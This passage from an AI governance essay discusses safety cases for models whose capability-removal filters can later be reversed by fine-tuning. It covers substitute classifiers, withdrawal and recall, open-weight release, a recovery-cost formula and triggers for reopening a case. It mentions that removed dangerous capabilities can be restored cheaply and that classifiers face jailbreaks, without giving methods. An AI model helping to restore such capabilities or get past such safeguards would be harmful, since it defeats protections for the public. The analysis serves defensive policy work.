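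Next, the developer can look for a substitute safeguard, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous answers. A control argument then replaces the inability argument, and it requires new evidence about how well the classifier resists jailbreaks. The developer might also keep the model in service without credit for inability, arguing that attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

If no substitute works by the deadline, the developer should remove the model from service, at least for the affected users. It also needs to check other products that rely on the model, because a company may be using it to answer requests that a stronger model has blocked, as Anthropic does with some of its older models.

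The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* provides for most of these responses. When a risk is unacceptable, signatories must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again. They must also take appropriate measures if they can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. In the invented example, that would be the situation in the months between reopening and withdrawal, when the filter still deserves some credit but the developer can see that it soon won't.

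### Hosted models and open weights

All of this assumes that the developer controls the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, it has far fewer options.

| Response | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Interim limits | The developer can switch off a tool or fine-tuning the same day | The developer can pause new downloads from its own site |
| Substitute safeguards | It can filter and monitor every user's requests | It can release a safer version, which attackers can ignore |
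| New argument | Safeguards now control the risk | The risk is acceptable even with the capability restored |
| Removal from service | It can shut the model down | Existing copies keep working |

According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 include recalling models. A recall could make a developer remove a model's files and might persuade hosting sites to do the same, but it wouldn't reach copies on private computers.

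Redwood Research suggests forecasting improvements in elicitation as well as monitoring them. With open weights, the developer has to rely mainly on the forecast and allow for future loss of credit before release. A simple proposal is to require

recovery cost at release ≥ withdrawal threshold × rⁿ,

where n is the number of years people are likely to use the model. With a withdrawal threshold of $10,000, a sixfold yearly fall and three years of use, the cost at release would have to be at least $2.16 million. Allowing for one sudden fivefold drop would raise that to $10.8 million. The $100,000 filter would qualify only if its recovery cost fell by no more than about 2.15-fold a year.

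O'Brien and colleagues thought that good data for reversing their filter might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. That is far below $2.16 million, so a developer using these figures could not give such a filter any credit in an open release. The developer could still release the model if the risk was acceptable with the capability fully restored, perhaps because the model was too weak overall to be dangerous.

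The developer could also offer the model as a hosted service first and release the weights later, which the Code lists as a possible safeguard. A year of attacks on the hosted version, including fine-tuning by invited researchers, would give the developer some evidence of how fast the recovery cost was falling while it could still withhold the weights. The evidence would be incomplete, because some attackers might wait for the weights before trying.

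### Objections to reopening triggers

Frequent triggers could produce so many false alarms that staff stop taking them seriously, or spend their time on paperwork instead of safety research. The number of false alarms depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose a model succeeds 20 per cent of the time and its true ability never changes. If the developer runs 60 independent trials at each of two tests, the second score will by chance be at least 5 points higher than the first about a quarter of the time, and at least 15 points higher about 2 per cent of the time. A 15-point threshold, half of a 30-point margin, would therefore cause few false alarms, though there would be more if the trials were not independent.

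The developer can also limit how much it re-examines. If every alarm led to a review as long as the one of DeepMind's case, 12 alarms a year would occupy four people full-time. But those reviewers, especially the ones with more experience of AI and safety assurance, noticed many of the main problems on their first reading. A brief expert assessment could therefore settle many alarms, and a full review could focus on the claims that a finding affects.

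A more serious objection is that triggers give the developer a reason not to re-test, since a company that doesn't test has no bad result to report. Goemans and colleagues worry about incentives against shutdown, and those incentives also discourage searching for problems. The best reply is to make credit expire on a fixed date unless the developer renews it with a new test. An expiry date would also help prevent what Feakins and colleagues, citing a critic from 2008, call safety case "shelf-ware", documents that stay on the shelf after approval.

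A developer could still renew the credit with an easy test, so outsiders need access too. The Code requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These duties don't apply to a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for the same risk. A developer might try to use a credited inability to claim that exemption. If that worked, outsiders would lose access to the model whose inability most needed checking.

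A company can satisfy the Code by giving risk monitoring to an executive who isn't responsible for research or products. That removes one conflict of interest, but the executive still works for a company that loses money when it withdraws a model. Fixed deadlines and published results would make it harder for anyone to delay.

Judging an old model by methods that didn't exist when it was released usually doesn't change the standard, because the attackers' budget and the harm to prevent are the same as before. The developer has only learned that the model doesn't meet that standard, or that a cheaper attack now exists. Developers may also complain that this is unfair, but their complaint is stronger if a regulator changes the threshold. In the worked example, raising the withdrawal threshold from $10,000 to $20,000 would bring withdrawal forward from about 15 months to 11, even though the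 attack cost was as expected. The regulator should have to justify such a change separately.

The last objection is that an inability deserved no credit in the first place if someone can reverse it cheaply. This is largely right for open weights and fine-tuning services. If a competent group can restore a capability for $79, the filter should get little credit against that group, and withdrawing the credit later only corrects a mistake made at release. But a person who can only send messages to a hosted model can't fine-tune it. The filter may deserve credit against that person as long as the weights stay secure and the system offers no other source of the missing knowledge. The developer should therefore state the credit separately for each kind of access, and set it to zero wherever the recovery cost is already below the withdrawal threshold.
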